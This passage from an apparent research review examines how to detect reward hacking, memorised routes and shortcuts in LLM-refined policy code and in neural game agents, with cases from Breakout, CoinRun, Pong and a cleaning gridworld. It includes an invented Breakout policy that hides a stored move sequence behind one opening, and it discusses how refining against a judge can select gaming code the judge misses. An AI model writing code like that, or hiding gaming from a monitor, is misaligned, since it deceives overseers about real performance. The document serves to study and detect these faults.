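| Layout constant | A number like any other | The same number calculated from other constants |
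| Simulator quirk | An odd move without a reason | The same move with a plausible comment |
| Environment mutation | A write to the simulator's data | A write inside a helper function |
| Overfitting by selection | Nothing | None needed |

Seed branches and action tables are the easiest to find because a general policy doesn't need them. The fixed opening behind `if size == 136` in the StarCraft program is harder to find because measuring the input is normal. A reader can often spot mutation that a syntax check misses, as in Gallego's experiments, where the method name `fill` suggests a change.

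A threshold tuned to one map looks the same as one that works everywhere. A reader who knows the game may recognise the 432 in Weng's Breakout program, but few numbers have such a clear meaning. In *Scheduling That Speaks* (2026), a policy for ordering factory jobs adds up features with weights such as 0.79 and −1.84, and picks a rule if the total is positive. A reader can follow the calculation and explain the choice, but can't tell from the code whether 0.79 would still be a good weight in another factory. The paper leaves tests with human readers to future work.

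Reading the code does not reveal overfitting by selection, because a value that scored best by luck looks like any other number. The evidence is in the log, which shows how many values the loop tried and how few episodes it tested them on.

Some policies are hard to check by reading their code. The behaviour of an online planner, such as Weng's Ant program, depends on its simulation results as well as its code. A kernel regression chooses an action by averaging recorded actions, giving more weight to those from similar situations. Its code may be ten clear lines, but its behaviour comes from the recordings, and a reader can't inspect thousands of them.

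*Evaluating Interpretable Reinforcement Learning by Distilling Policies into Programs* (2025) makes a similar point about the form of a policy. It cites user studies in which people understood decision trees more easily than formulas, but its own results depended on the metric. Measured by size, a neural network could be easier to interpret than a tree with a similar number of parameters. The amount of code is also a problem. Zhao and colleagues warn that agents now produce more code than developers can meaningfully review, and a refinement loop multiplies that amount by the number of candidates.

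### Refining against a judge

A fast audit or judge could run inside the refinement loop and reject suspicious programs before scoring, as Siboni and colleagues suggest for their audit. But the loop may then select programs that game the test in ways the audit or judge can't detect. Researchers studying how reasoning models are trained have warned that optimising against a monitor can promote concealment, though nobody seems to have measured this in loops that refine policy code.

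Selection could have this effect even if the model never tried to hide anything. Suppose a judge misses one gaming program in six, as GPT-5 did in *EvilGenie*, and a loop produces 12 of them. If the errors are independent, the judge misses at least one about 89% of the time, and that program's inflated score makes it likely to be selected. Feedback could make this worse. If the judge tells the model to remove `if seed == 7`, the model may replace it with a check on the ball's first position as an attempted fix.

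A hard rule, such as running the policy in a separate process, doesn't carry the same risk, because rewording the code can't get around it. When a judgement depends on reading the code, it is safer to let the loop finish, freeze the program and then review it. A review loses its value as a check once it guides development, just as a sealed set of seeds does once its scores are used that way, so the reviewer's comments should go back into the same loop only if another reviewer will check the result.

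### A worked review

A review is most useful when each suspicion leads to a test. *TestJack* (Yao, Wang et al., 2026) applies this approach to software. An agent reads a program that passed its benchmark and looks for special-casing and "ghost branches", code that the original tests never run. For each suspicion, it writes a new test, which counts only if the benchmark's own solution passes it and the suspect program fails. A second agent then checks that the task required the tested behaviour. This process rejected 1,545 of 4,487 programs that had passed (34.4%), though many of these were incomplete solutions rather than attempts to game the tests.

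A game usually has no reference solution, so a reviewer of policy code has to compare the program with an edited copy of itself. Consider this invented policy for the simplified Breakout, which scored perfectly on five development seeds:

```
ROUTE = [LEFT] * 9 + [STAY] * 4 + [RIGHT] * 6

def policy(obs, memory):
    t = memory["t"] = memory.get("t", -1) + 1
    if t == 0:
        memory["replay"] = (obs.ball_x == 41 and obs.ball_dx < 0)
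    if memory["replay"] and t < len(ROUTE):
        return ROUTE[t]

    x = obs.ball_x + obs.ball_dx * steps_to_paddle(obs)
    if x > 152:
        x = 2 * 152 - x              # bounce off the right wall
    if obs.bricks_left < 9:
        x = x + 5                    # change the angle late in the game
    if abs(x - obs.paddle_x) < 3:
        return STAY
    return LEFT if x < obs.paddle_x else RIGHT
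```

Most readers would notice `ROUTE` and the check for column 41 first. Together they play 19 stored moves after one specific opening, which an ordinary test on fresh seeds may never reach. If the ball can start in any of 160 columns and move left or right, the branch runs in one episode out of 320, and 100 fresh seeds would miss it about 73% of the time. The reviewer should start an episode with exactly that opening and run the program with and without the branch. If the program does equally well without it, the branch is harmless and can be removed. If the program loses the ball, the stored moves were hiding a fault in the prediction, and the reviewer should try neighbouring columns, where the same fault may appear because there are no stored moves to hide it.

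Running the program on a screen ten pixels wider would show whether it depends on the number 152, which it almost certainly does. If the program will only ever play standard Breakout, the reviewer might just record that dependence.

The late-game rule has a sensible comment, but the comment doesn't show that the rule helps. The reviewer can delete the rule and run both versions on the same fresh seeds. If the difference in return has a standard deviation of 100 points across seeds, 400 seeds will give the average difference a standard error of 5 points. A clear gain in return from the rule would justify keeping it, however odd the numbers 9 and 5 look. If there is no gain, the rule probably survived by luck or because of one development episode.

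The function `steps_to_paddle` is defined elsewhere, so the reviewer has to find it and read it too. It might calculate the time from the ball's height and speed, or it might run the simulator forward. Running the policy in a separate process that receives only `obs` would show which, because the program will crash if the helper needs the simulator.

A reviewer can't tell from the code how the loop arrived at the three-pixel error that the paddle ignores. The log might record that the loop tried eight values on five seeds, in which case the perfect score would be partly due to selection bias. Comparing two, three and four pixels on the same 400 seeds would show whether the choice matters, and a final run on unused seeds would give an unbiased score for the version the reviewer keeps.

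Missing code is the easiest fault to overlook. The program predicts a bounce off the right wall but not off the left one. It will usually recover because it makes a new prediction at every step, and in the five development episodes the ball may never have come off the left wall at a steep enough angle to cause a loss. A reviewer who checks only the suspicious lines will not find this fault. Episodes that start with the ball heading for the left wall at different speeds would expose it, but the reviewer has to think of testing the left wall.

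## How memorisation and shortcuts are found in neural agents

A reviewer who overlooks the missing left wall in that Breakout program can reread the code and find where the wall should be, but a neural network has no such line to check. Researchers have therefore found most faults in neural agents by changing the game and watching the score, and have usually looked inside the network afterwards to explain the result.

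### Memorised levels

Researchers traditionally trained and tested game-playing networks on the same levels. *Illuminating Generalization in Deep Reinforcement Learning through Procedural Level Generation* (2018) found that networks trained this way on simple arcade games overfitted heavily, and concluded that such policies "merely memorize certain action sequences". Generating new levels throughout training overcame this problem, but a network could then overfit to the level generator, like the hypothetical maze policy that relies on exits in the bottom row. In simulated control tasks, *A Dissection of Overfitting and Generalization in Continuous Reinforcement Learning* (2018) found that networks generalised well once the training data was varied enough, but overfitted more when they worked from natural images.

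*Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2018) used the game CoinRun to measure how much variety a network needs in its training levels. The player runs from left to right, dodges enemies and saws, and collects a coin at the far end, and a generator builds each level from a seed. Eight agents trained on fixed sets of 100 to 16,000 levels, and a ninth trained on a new level in every episode, about two million in all. Agents with fewer than 4,000 levels overfitted substantially, and overfitting was still noticeable at 16,000. *Leveraging Procedural Generation to Benchmark Reinforcement Learning* (2019) repeated the measurement on a suite of generated games called Procgen and found that agents needed as many as 10,000 levels to close the gap between their scores on training levels and new ones.

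Comparing performance on training levels and new levels is the same test as comparing development seeds and held-out seeds, and it doesn't require looking inside the network. The number of levels is much larger than the five or ten seeds of a typical refinement loop because a network, unlike a language model, starts with no information about game objects such as coins or saws.

### Coins, cheese and keys in new places

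Testing an agent on new levels from the same generator can't show whether it relies on something the generator never varies. In CoinRun the coin is always at the right-hand end, so getting the coin and running to the right earn the same reward on every seed. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) tested which goal agents had learned by moving the objects. With the coin in random places, the CoinRun agent still ran to the end of the level. In a maze game where the cheese had always been in the upper right corner, the agent ignored the moved cheese and went to the corner. These agents could still dodge and navigate, but they used those skills to reach the wrong place, a fault called goal misgeneralisation.

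Counting collected coins can hide the fault. In *CoinRun* (2023), a paper that shares the game's name, a trained agent got the moved coin in 59.13% of levels, but a baseline agent got it in 55.50%, because the coin often lies on the way to the right. The trained agent didn't turn back for a coin it had missed, and its small advantage may come only from avoiding monsters and lava.

The remedy is to vary the condition during development, which also worked for policy code. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reproduced the CoinRun result, then trained an agent with the coin anywhere in the rightmost 20% of the level. That agent found coins anywhere in the level.

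A behavioural test works only if it includes cases where the shortcut and the intended goal lead to different behaviour. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) calls these distinguishing levels. In one of its games, the agent needs keys to open chests, and only the chests earn a reward. With 3 keys and 10 chests, an agent that has learned to collect keys does nearly as well as one that has learned to open chests, because opening chests takes every key. With 10 keys and 3 chests, the key-collecting agent makes long detours for keys it doesn't need. The experimenter has to suspect this shortcut before building the second kind of level, and a network's weights don't readily show which shortcuts to test for.

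### Slightly altered Atari games

Atari games have no generator, so researchers first altered them by overwriting the console's memory while the game ran. *HackAtari* (2024) offered 50 variations on 16 games. *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence* (Blüml, Tatai and colleagues, 2025) extended the set to more than 224 variations on over 33 games and tested many kinds of agent on it.

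The researchers concentrated on changes that make a game easier, because a lower score in a harder game may only reflect the difficulty. In one variation of Freeway, where a chicken crosses a road, all the cars stand still. In Frostbite, the drifting ice blocks stop moving. In Space Invaders, the player's shields shift sideways by one to three pixels, which people often don't notice. The agents had trained for 200 million frames with sticky actions, meaning the game repeated the previous action with a probability of 0.25, so a fixed list of moves could not explain their original scores.

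Every type of agent lost a large part of its score across the variations. IMPALA, the most robust of the standard networks, lost more than half its score on 10 of 15 games, although its average over the larger set of variations stayed above the average of expert human players. About 130 people also played those 15 games. Each practised one game for 10 to 15 minutes, then played the original and a variation for 15 minutes each. People scored much higher on the variation than on the original in 11 games, and clearly higher in two. They scored slightly lower in Bank Heist, where the variation adds police cars, and lower still in Ms. Pac-Man, where it changes the maze.

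The contrast between people and networks in these 15 games is partly due to how Blüml and colleagues chose the variations. For each game, they picked one on which most agents did worse and on which they expected people to do at least as well. Scores also dropped in the wider test on about 30 variations of 17 games, which depends less on that choice.

Agents that choose actions with a decision tree lost the least performance, about 20% overall. The tree is a flowchart of yes-or-no questions about the objects on the screen. Colour changes had little effect on these agents because their input is a list of objects. Most changes to the rules of play still hurt them, so a policy that people can read can still rely on shortcuts.

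In the most recent work, Delfosse, Emunds and colleagues (2026) rewrote more than 45 Atari games as editable source code in *JAXtari*. They trained networks with PPO on 15 unmodified games, then tested them on altered versions without further training. Most alterations lowered the score, even when they simplified the game or only swapped one picture for another. Delfosse and colleagues caution that some alterations change the objective or the best strategy, so a lower score in those cases is not evidence of a shortcut. The rewritten games run entirely on a graphics processor, so an agent can play 100 million steps in under an hour, which makes it practical to train on varied versions from the start.

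### Looking inside a CoinRun agent

*Understanding RL Vision* (2020) is an early detailed attempt to interpret a game-playing network. A network trained with PPO chooses actions and also estimates how well the episode will go, an estimate called the value function. The researchers used attribution to calculate how much each part of a hidden layer raised or lowered this estimate, and to mark the corresponding parts of the screen. They grouped these contributions into a few features, including one that responded to coins and another that responded to saws.

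The agent failed about one level in 200. The researchers examined some of these failures step by step and could usually explain them. In one, an enemy moved in front of a saw while the agent was in the air, and the agent, which has no memory, drifted into the saw. Attribution helped explain failures already seen in the agent's behaviour, but it did not predict which levels the agent would fail.

It did turn up two errors that the agent's play would not have revealed. The researchers searched for moments when events differed most from the network's estimate. At one such moment, the estimated chance of success jumped from 95% to 98% because the network mistook a curved yellow-brown shape in the background for a coin. At another, it dropped from 94% to 85% because the network mistook the crouching player for a saw. Each error lasted a single time step and did not affect the agent's play.

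To check their interpretation of the features, the researchers edited the network's weights to stop it responding to saws. Failures caused by saws rose from 0.37% to 12.76% of levels, and other kinds of failure hardly changed. But when they made the saws invisible to the original network, it failed on 32.20% of levels, so the edited network could still detect many saws in some way the analysis had missed. In a program, a search for every use of `saw_x` would normally find all the ways the program detects saws.

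The analysis worked much less well on networks that had memorised their levels. The researchers trained two networks on each of seven sets of levels, and two people rated how much sense eight features of each network made. The table averages the results for four of the sets.

| Levels in training | Success on those levels | Success on new levels | Features rated interpretable |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 100% | 63% | 20% |
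| 1,000 | 100% | 74% | 14% |
| 10,000 | 99% | 97% | 68% |
| 100,000 | 99% | 99% | 84% |

After training on 100 levels, the network's value estimate rose smoothly through the episode and depended on irrelevant background objects, as if the network had memorised how many steps remained. This resembles open-loop replay. The researchers already knew that the network had trained on only 100 levels, so their analysis described the memorisation but didn't discover it. The ratings were also noisy. For one of the 100-level networks, one rater found 52.5% of the features interpretable and the other 8.75%. Rating was tedious, so the researchers stopped once they thought the trend was clear. They suggest that features are interpretable only if the training levels are varied enough, but call this explanation highly unproven.

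If the pattern holds, a stored route is hard to spot in a neural agent, even though it is one of the easiest faults to spot in code.

In the original levels, the coin and the end of the level always appear together, so attribution could be accurate there and still not show which of the two the agent would pursue when they were apart. The interface showed the coin raising the network's estimate of success, which suggests that the agent pursues coins. When other researchers later ran the same published network on levels with the coin moved, it ignored the coin unless it happened to run into it. The two teams used slightly different versions of the game, but the network still reached the end of the level competently.

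### Features in the maze agent

In *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023) later studied the agent that seeks the upper right corner of the maze. Its network has 3.5 million parameters and was trained on 100,000 mazes with the cheese always in the top-right 5×5 squares. The researchers knew about the fault from the agent's behaviour and wanted to find its source.

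The maze agent's behaviour was more complex than "go to the corner". In about 5,000 mazes where the routes to the cheese and the corner separate at some square, the agent reached the cheese 71.4% of the time. A formula based on three distances predicted its choice 82.4% of the time. The agent was more likely to go for the cheese when it was close in a straight line, even after the researchers accounted for walking distance.

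A layer about halfway through the network produces 128 grids of 16×16 numbers at each step, called channels. Mini and colleagues looked at the channels with the cheese in different places and found 11 whose activity followed its position. They then replaced the numbers in those channels with numbers recorded in another maze. The agent's preferred move at the decisive square changed in 40% of 200 mazes when the cheese was somewhere else in the other maze, and in 11% when it was in the same place. Raising just one of the layer's 32,768 numbers often sent the agent towards the corresponding part of the maze.

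These 11 channels follow the cheese, the intended goal, and not the corner that caused the fault. Moving the real cheese also had a stronger effect than editing the channels, so the network must contain other, unidentified parts that track the cheese. Mini and colleagues found a pattern of activity that made the agent seek the corner more when they added it, but subtracting it did not make the agent seek the corner less, so they could steer the agent but had not repaired it. A team of six built their own maze editor and analysis tools to study this one fault in one small game. Training with the cheese in varied places would probably have been a much easier repair.

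### Automated tools for larger networks

More recent methods are meant to replace inspection by eye. A sparse autoencoder is a second network trained to express each pattern of activity in the network being studied as a combination of a few entries from a large dictionary. Researchers hope that each entry will stand for one concept. *Detecting and Explaining Robot Policy Failures from Sparse Internal Features* (Ahmed, Nag and colleagues, 2026) applies this method to networks that turn camera images and a written instruction into robot arm movements.

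One study fixed a list of concepts in advance, such as "gripper near the bowl" and "gripper closing next". It named a dictionary entry after a concept only if the concept was true nearly every time the entry was active, and kept the name only if this also held in separate episodes. For movement concepts, the study forced the entry to stay active and observed how the arm moved. In the robot policy OpenVLA, this raised the share of steps in which the arm moved in the named direction from 0–25% to 92–100% for 12 of 14 concepts.

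An alarm based on the named entries then detected failing attempts about as well as one that used the network's full activity, with half as many false alarms on one of the robot policies. The entries could also suggest why an attempt failed. If the gripper closes short of the bowl, for example, they may indicate that the network closed it too early, not that it located the bowl wrongly. But the alarm learns its weights from recorded successes and failures, so people have to observe failures before it can recognise new ones. Because it detects attempts that are going wrong, it may also miss a policy that games its test, since that policy appears to be doing well.

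Researchers disagree about how much such networks memorise. Swann and colleagues reported that most dictionary entries in two robot policies respond only to a narrow set of episodes or scenes, and that at most one in ten are general. Ahmed and colleagues dispute this finding and attribute it to how the dictionary was built, which averaged all the activity for a camera frame into one pattern. *Event-Grounded Sparse Autoencoders for Vision-Language-Action Policies* (2026) cautions that a robot policy's internal representations need not form clean concepts that carry over to other tasks. Someone reading policy code does not have this difficulty, because the code is the policy itself and not the output of a second model that might be wrong.

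Analysts can also study an agent without looking inside its network. *SPOTting the Future* (Gozlan and Goldman, 2026) samples actions the agent might take, simulates the results, and arranges them in a tree of possible futures. The tree shows later consequences that attribution at a single moment misses. The method needs only the policy and a simulator, so it would work on policy code too.

### The opponent's paddle in Pong

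In Pong, two paddles hit a ball back and forth, and a player scores when the other misses. Networks easily learn to win. *Visualizing and Understanding Atari Agents* used saliency maps to judge whether agents act for the right reasons. These maps highlight the parts of the screen that most affect an agent's decision, and the paper found that they helped non-experts reason about the agents. In Pong, they highlight the ball and both paddles, which looks sensible.

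*Interpretable Concept Bottlenecks to Align Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Delfosse, Sztwiertnia et al., 2024) presents agents that base their decisions on quantities people can name. One stage lists the objects on the screen and their positions, and the next calculates relations between them, such as distances and speeds. A small neural network then learns to choose actions from these relations, and an algorithm converts the network into a decision tree that imitates it.

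When they followed the tree's decisions in Pong, they saw that the agent compared the height of its own paddle with the height of the opponent's and largely ignored the ball. In policy code the difference would be one word:

```
target_y = ball_y       # the intended policy
target_y = enemy_y      # the shortcut
```

The shortcut works because the game moves the opponent's paddle to follow the ball with a slight delay, so the correlation between their heights is above 0.99. The ball also flickers on the screen, which makes the paddle the more reliable signal. These patterns hold on every seed, so no number of held-out episodes of ordinary Pong would have revealed the problem.

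Reading the tree raised the suspicion that agents follow the opponent's paddle instead of the ball, and Delfosse and colleagues tested this by changing the game. When they made the opponent invisible while it continued to play, both the tree agents and ordinary networks that learn from the screen image fell to about the level of random play. A missing paddle might confuse a network because the picture is unfamiliar. But agents also do badly in a second variation, where the opponent stays visible but stops moving after it returns the ball, which supports the explanation that they follow the paddle. Saliency maps of the ordinary networks had shown that the paddle mattered, but not that the networks were using it in place of the ball.

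Delfosse and colleagues fixed this by removing the opponent from the list of objects the agent could use, and the resulting agents played both ordinary Pong and the version with an invisible opponent. They also found specification gaming in Kangaroo, where a mother kangaroo is supposed to climb up to rescue her joey. Punching monkeys on the bottom floor earns more points, so agents stayed there, scored well and never finished the level. Adding a reward for approaching the joey solved the problem.

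This is the closest available comparison between a readable and an unreadable version of one policy, since the tree imitates a network trained on the same inputs. It isn't a controlled comparison, because nobody gave the small network to a second group of analysts to see whether they would find the same fault, and the ordinary networks that shared the fault were separately trained policies with different inputs. Much of the readability also came from the named inputs, which depended on software that extracts objects from the Atari's memory and on relations that people chose in advance. Training with these inputs was still faster, averaging 7.5 hours compared with 10.8 for the ordinary networks.

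### Code and networks side by side

*Synthesizing Programmatic Reinforcement Learning Policies with Large Language Model Guided Search* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2025) describes human inspection of programs as an extra safeguard. The Pong case supports this, but it is a single success, and there is no count of the readable policies whose shortcuts went unnoticed.

*Specification Gaming and a Constrained Reinforcement Learning Mitigation in a Cleaning Gridworld* (Osei, 2026) describes the same exploit in a hand-written program and a trained network. A robot in a small simulated world should carry dirt to a bin but can also hide it under a rug. The reward comes from a sensor that counts a covered square as clean. The program, which hides all the dirt, got the maximum sensor score on 20 random layouts and delivered nothing. A second program, written to deliver the dirt, scored almost the same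 and delivered 3.6 of the 4 pieces on average. The network, trained on the sensor's reward on one fixed layout, also learned to hide dirt and delivered none. Osei detected the gaming in both the hiding program and the network by comparing the sensor's score with the number of deliveries. This behavioural test requires a measure of what the designers want. A reader could quickly find the same fault in the hiding program from its `cover` command, but the network has no equivalent line to read.

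In the table below, "measured" means a study compared scores or detection rates in a controlled test, "reported once" means the evidence is one or two described cases, and "untested" means none of the studies discussed so far tried it.

| Fault | Reading the code or tree | Analysing the network | Changing the test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memorised episodes | Reported once: Weng's Montezuma route and VizDoom seed branches | Reported once: a CoinRun value estimate that seems to count steps | Measured for networks: 63% success on new levels after training on 100. Untested for the Montezuma route |
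| Dependence on a fixed position or layout | Reported once: Gallego's fixed table of four cleaners | Reported once: the maze agent, after its behaviour had shown the fault | Measured for both: moved coins for networks, smaller rooms for policy code |
| A cue that merely accompanies the right one | Reported once: the opponent's paddle in the Pong tree | Reported once, and misleading: saliency maps in Pong | Measured for both: Pong with the opponent hidden |
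| High score by an unintended but legal route | Reported once: punching monkeys in the Kangaroo tree | Untested | Measured for both: sensor score against deliveries in Osei's gridworld |
| Environment mutation | Measured for a syntax check, which passed all five of Gallego's attacks. Untested for human readers | Cannot arise if the network only submits actions | Reported once: Gallego's four social measures failed to expose an attack |
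| Overfitting by selection | Untested, and the text would look normal | Untested | Measured for refined instructions: Hu and Tang's drop of 13 to 20 points on fresh questions |

The first two columns consist almost entirely of single cases. The detection rates for model judges in the previous section come from ordinary programming tasks, so they do not supply the missing measurements for policy code. Most of the measurements are in the last column, and they apply to both kinds of policy. Reading a policy can suggest which change to make. The Pong researchers hid the opponent because it appeared in a tree, whereas the CoinRun researchers had to think of moving the coin themselves.

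### An experiment with planted shortcuts

None of these studies planted the same shortcut in a program and in a network and timed how long people took to find it. Pong would suit such an experiment. The experimenter could write two programs that play equally well, one following the ball and the other the opponent, and train a network to copy each. In ordinary games the ball and the opponent's paddle are at almost the same height, so a network trained only on those games to copy the second program might learn to follow the ball. The training would have to include some episodes in which the opponent stands still, and the experimenter would have to confirm that the opponent-following program and its copy fail the same altered game.

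Reviewers would then receive a policy at random in one of three forms: the source code, the network with attribution and channel-viewing tools, or a sealed policy that they can only run in an editable simulator. Half of the policies should be honest, so that reviewers gain nothing by suspecting every policy. A reviewer would succeed by correctly naming, within, say, two hours, a change to the game that makes the score collapse. This criterion can be checked automatically and applies equally to all three groups. If 80% of code readers and 40% of network analysts succeeded, about 23 reviews of faulty policies per group would be enough to detect the difference four times out of five. The experimenter should record tool-building time separately, since a team might reuse the tools for many networks.

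A second version of the source code should refer to raw memory, using `ram[21]` instead of `enemy_y`. If reviewers find the shortcut quickly in the first version but rarely in the second, the advantage comes from the named inputs, and a network given the same named inputs might share some of it.
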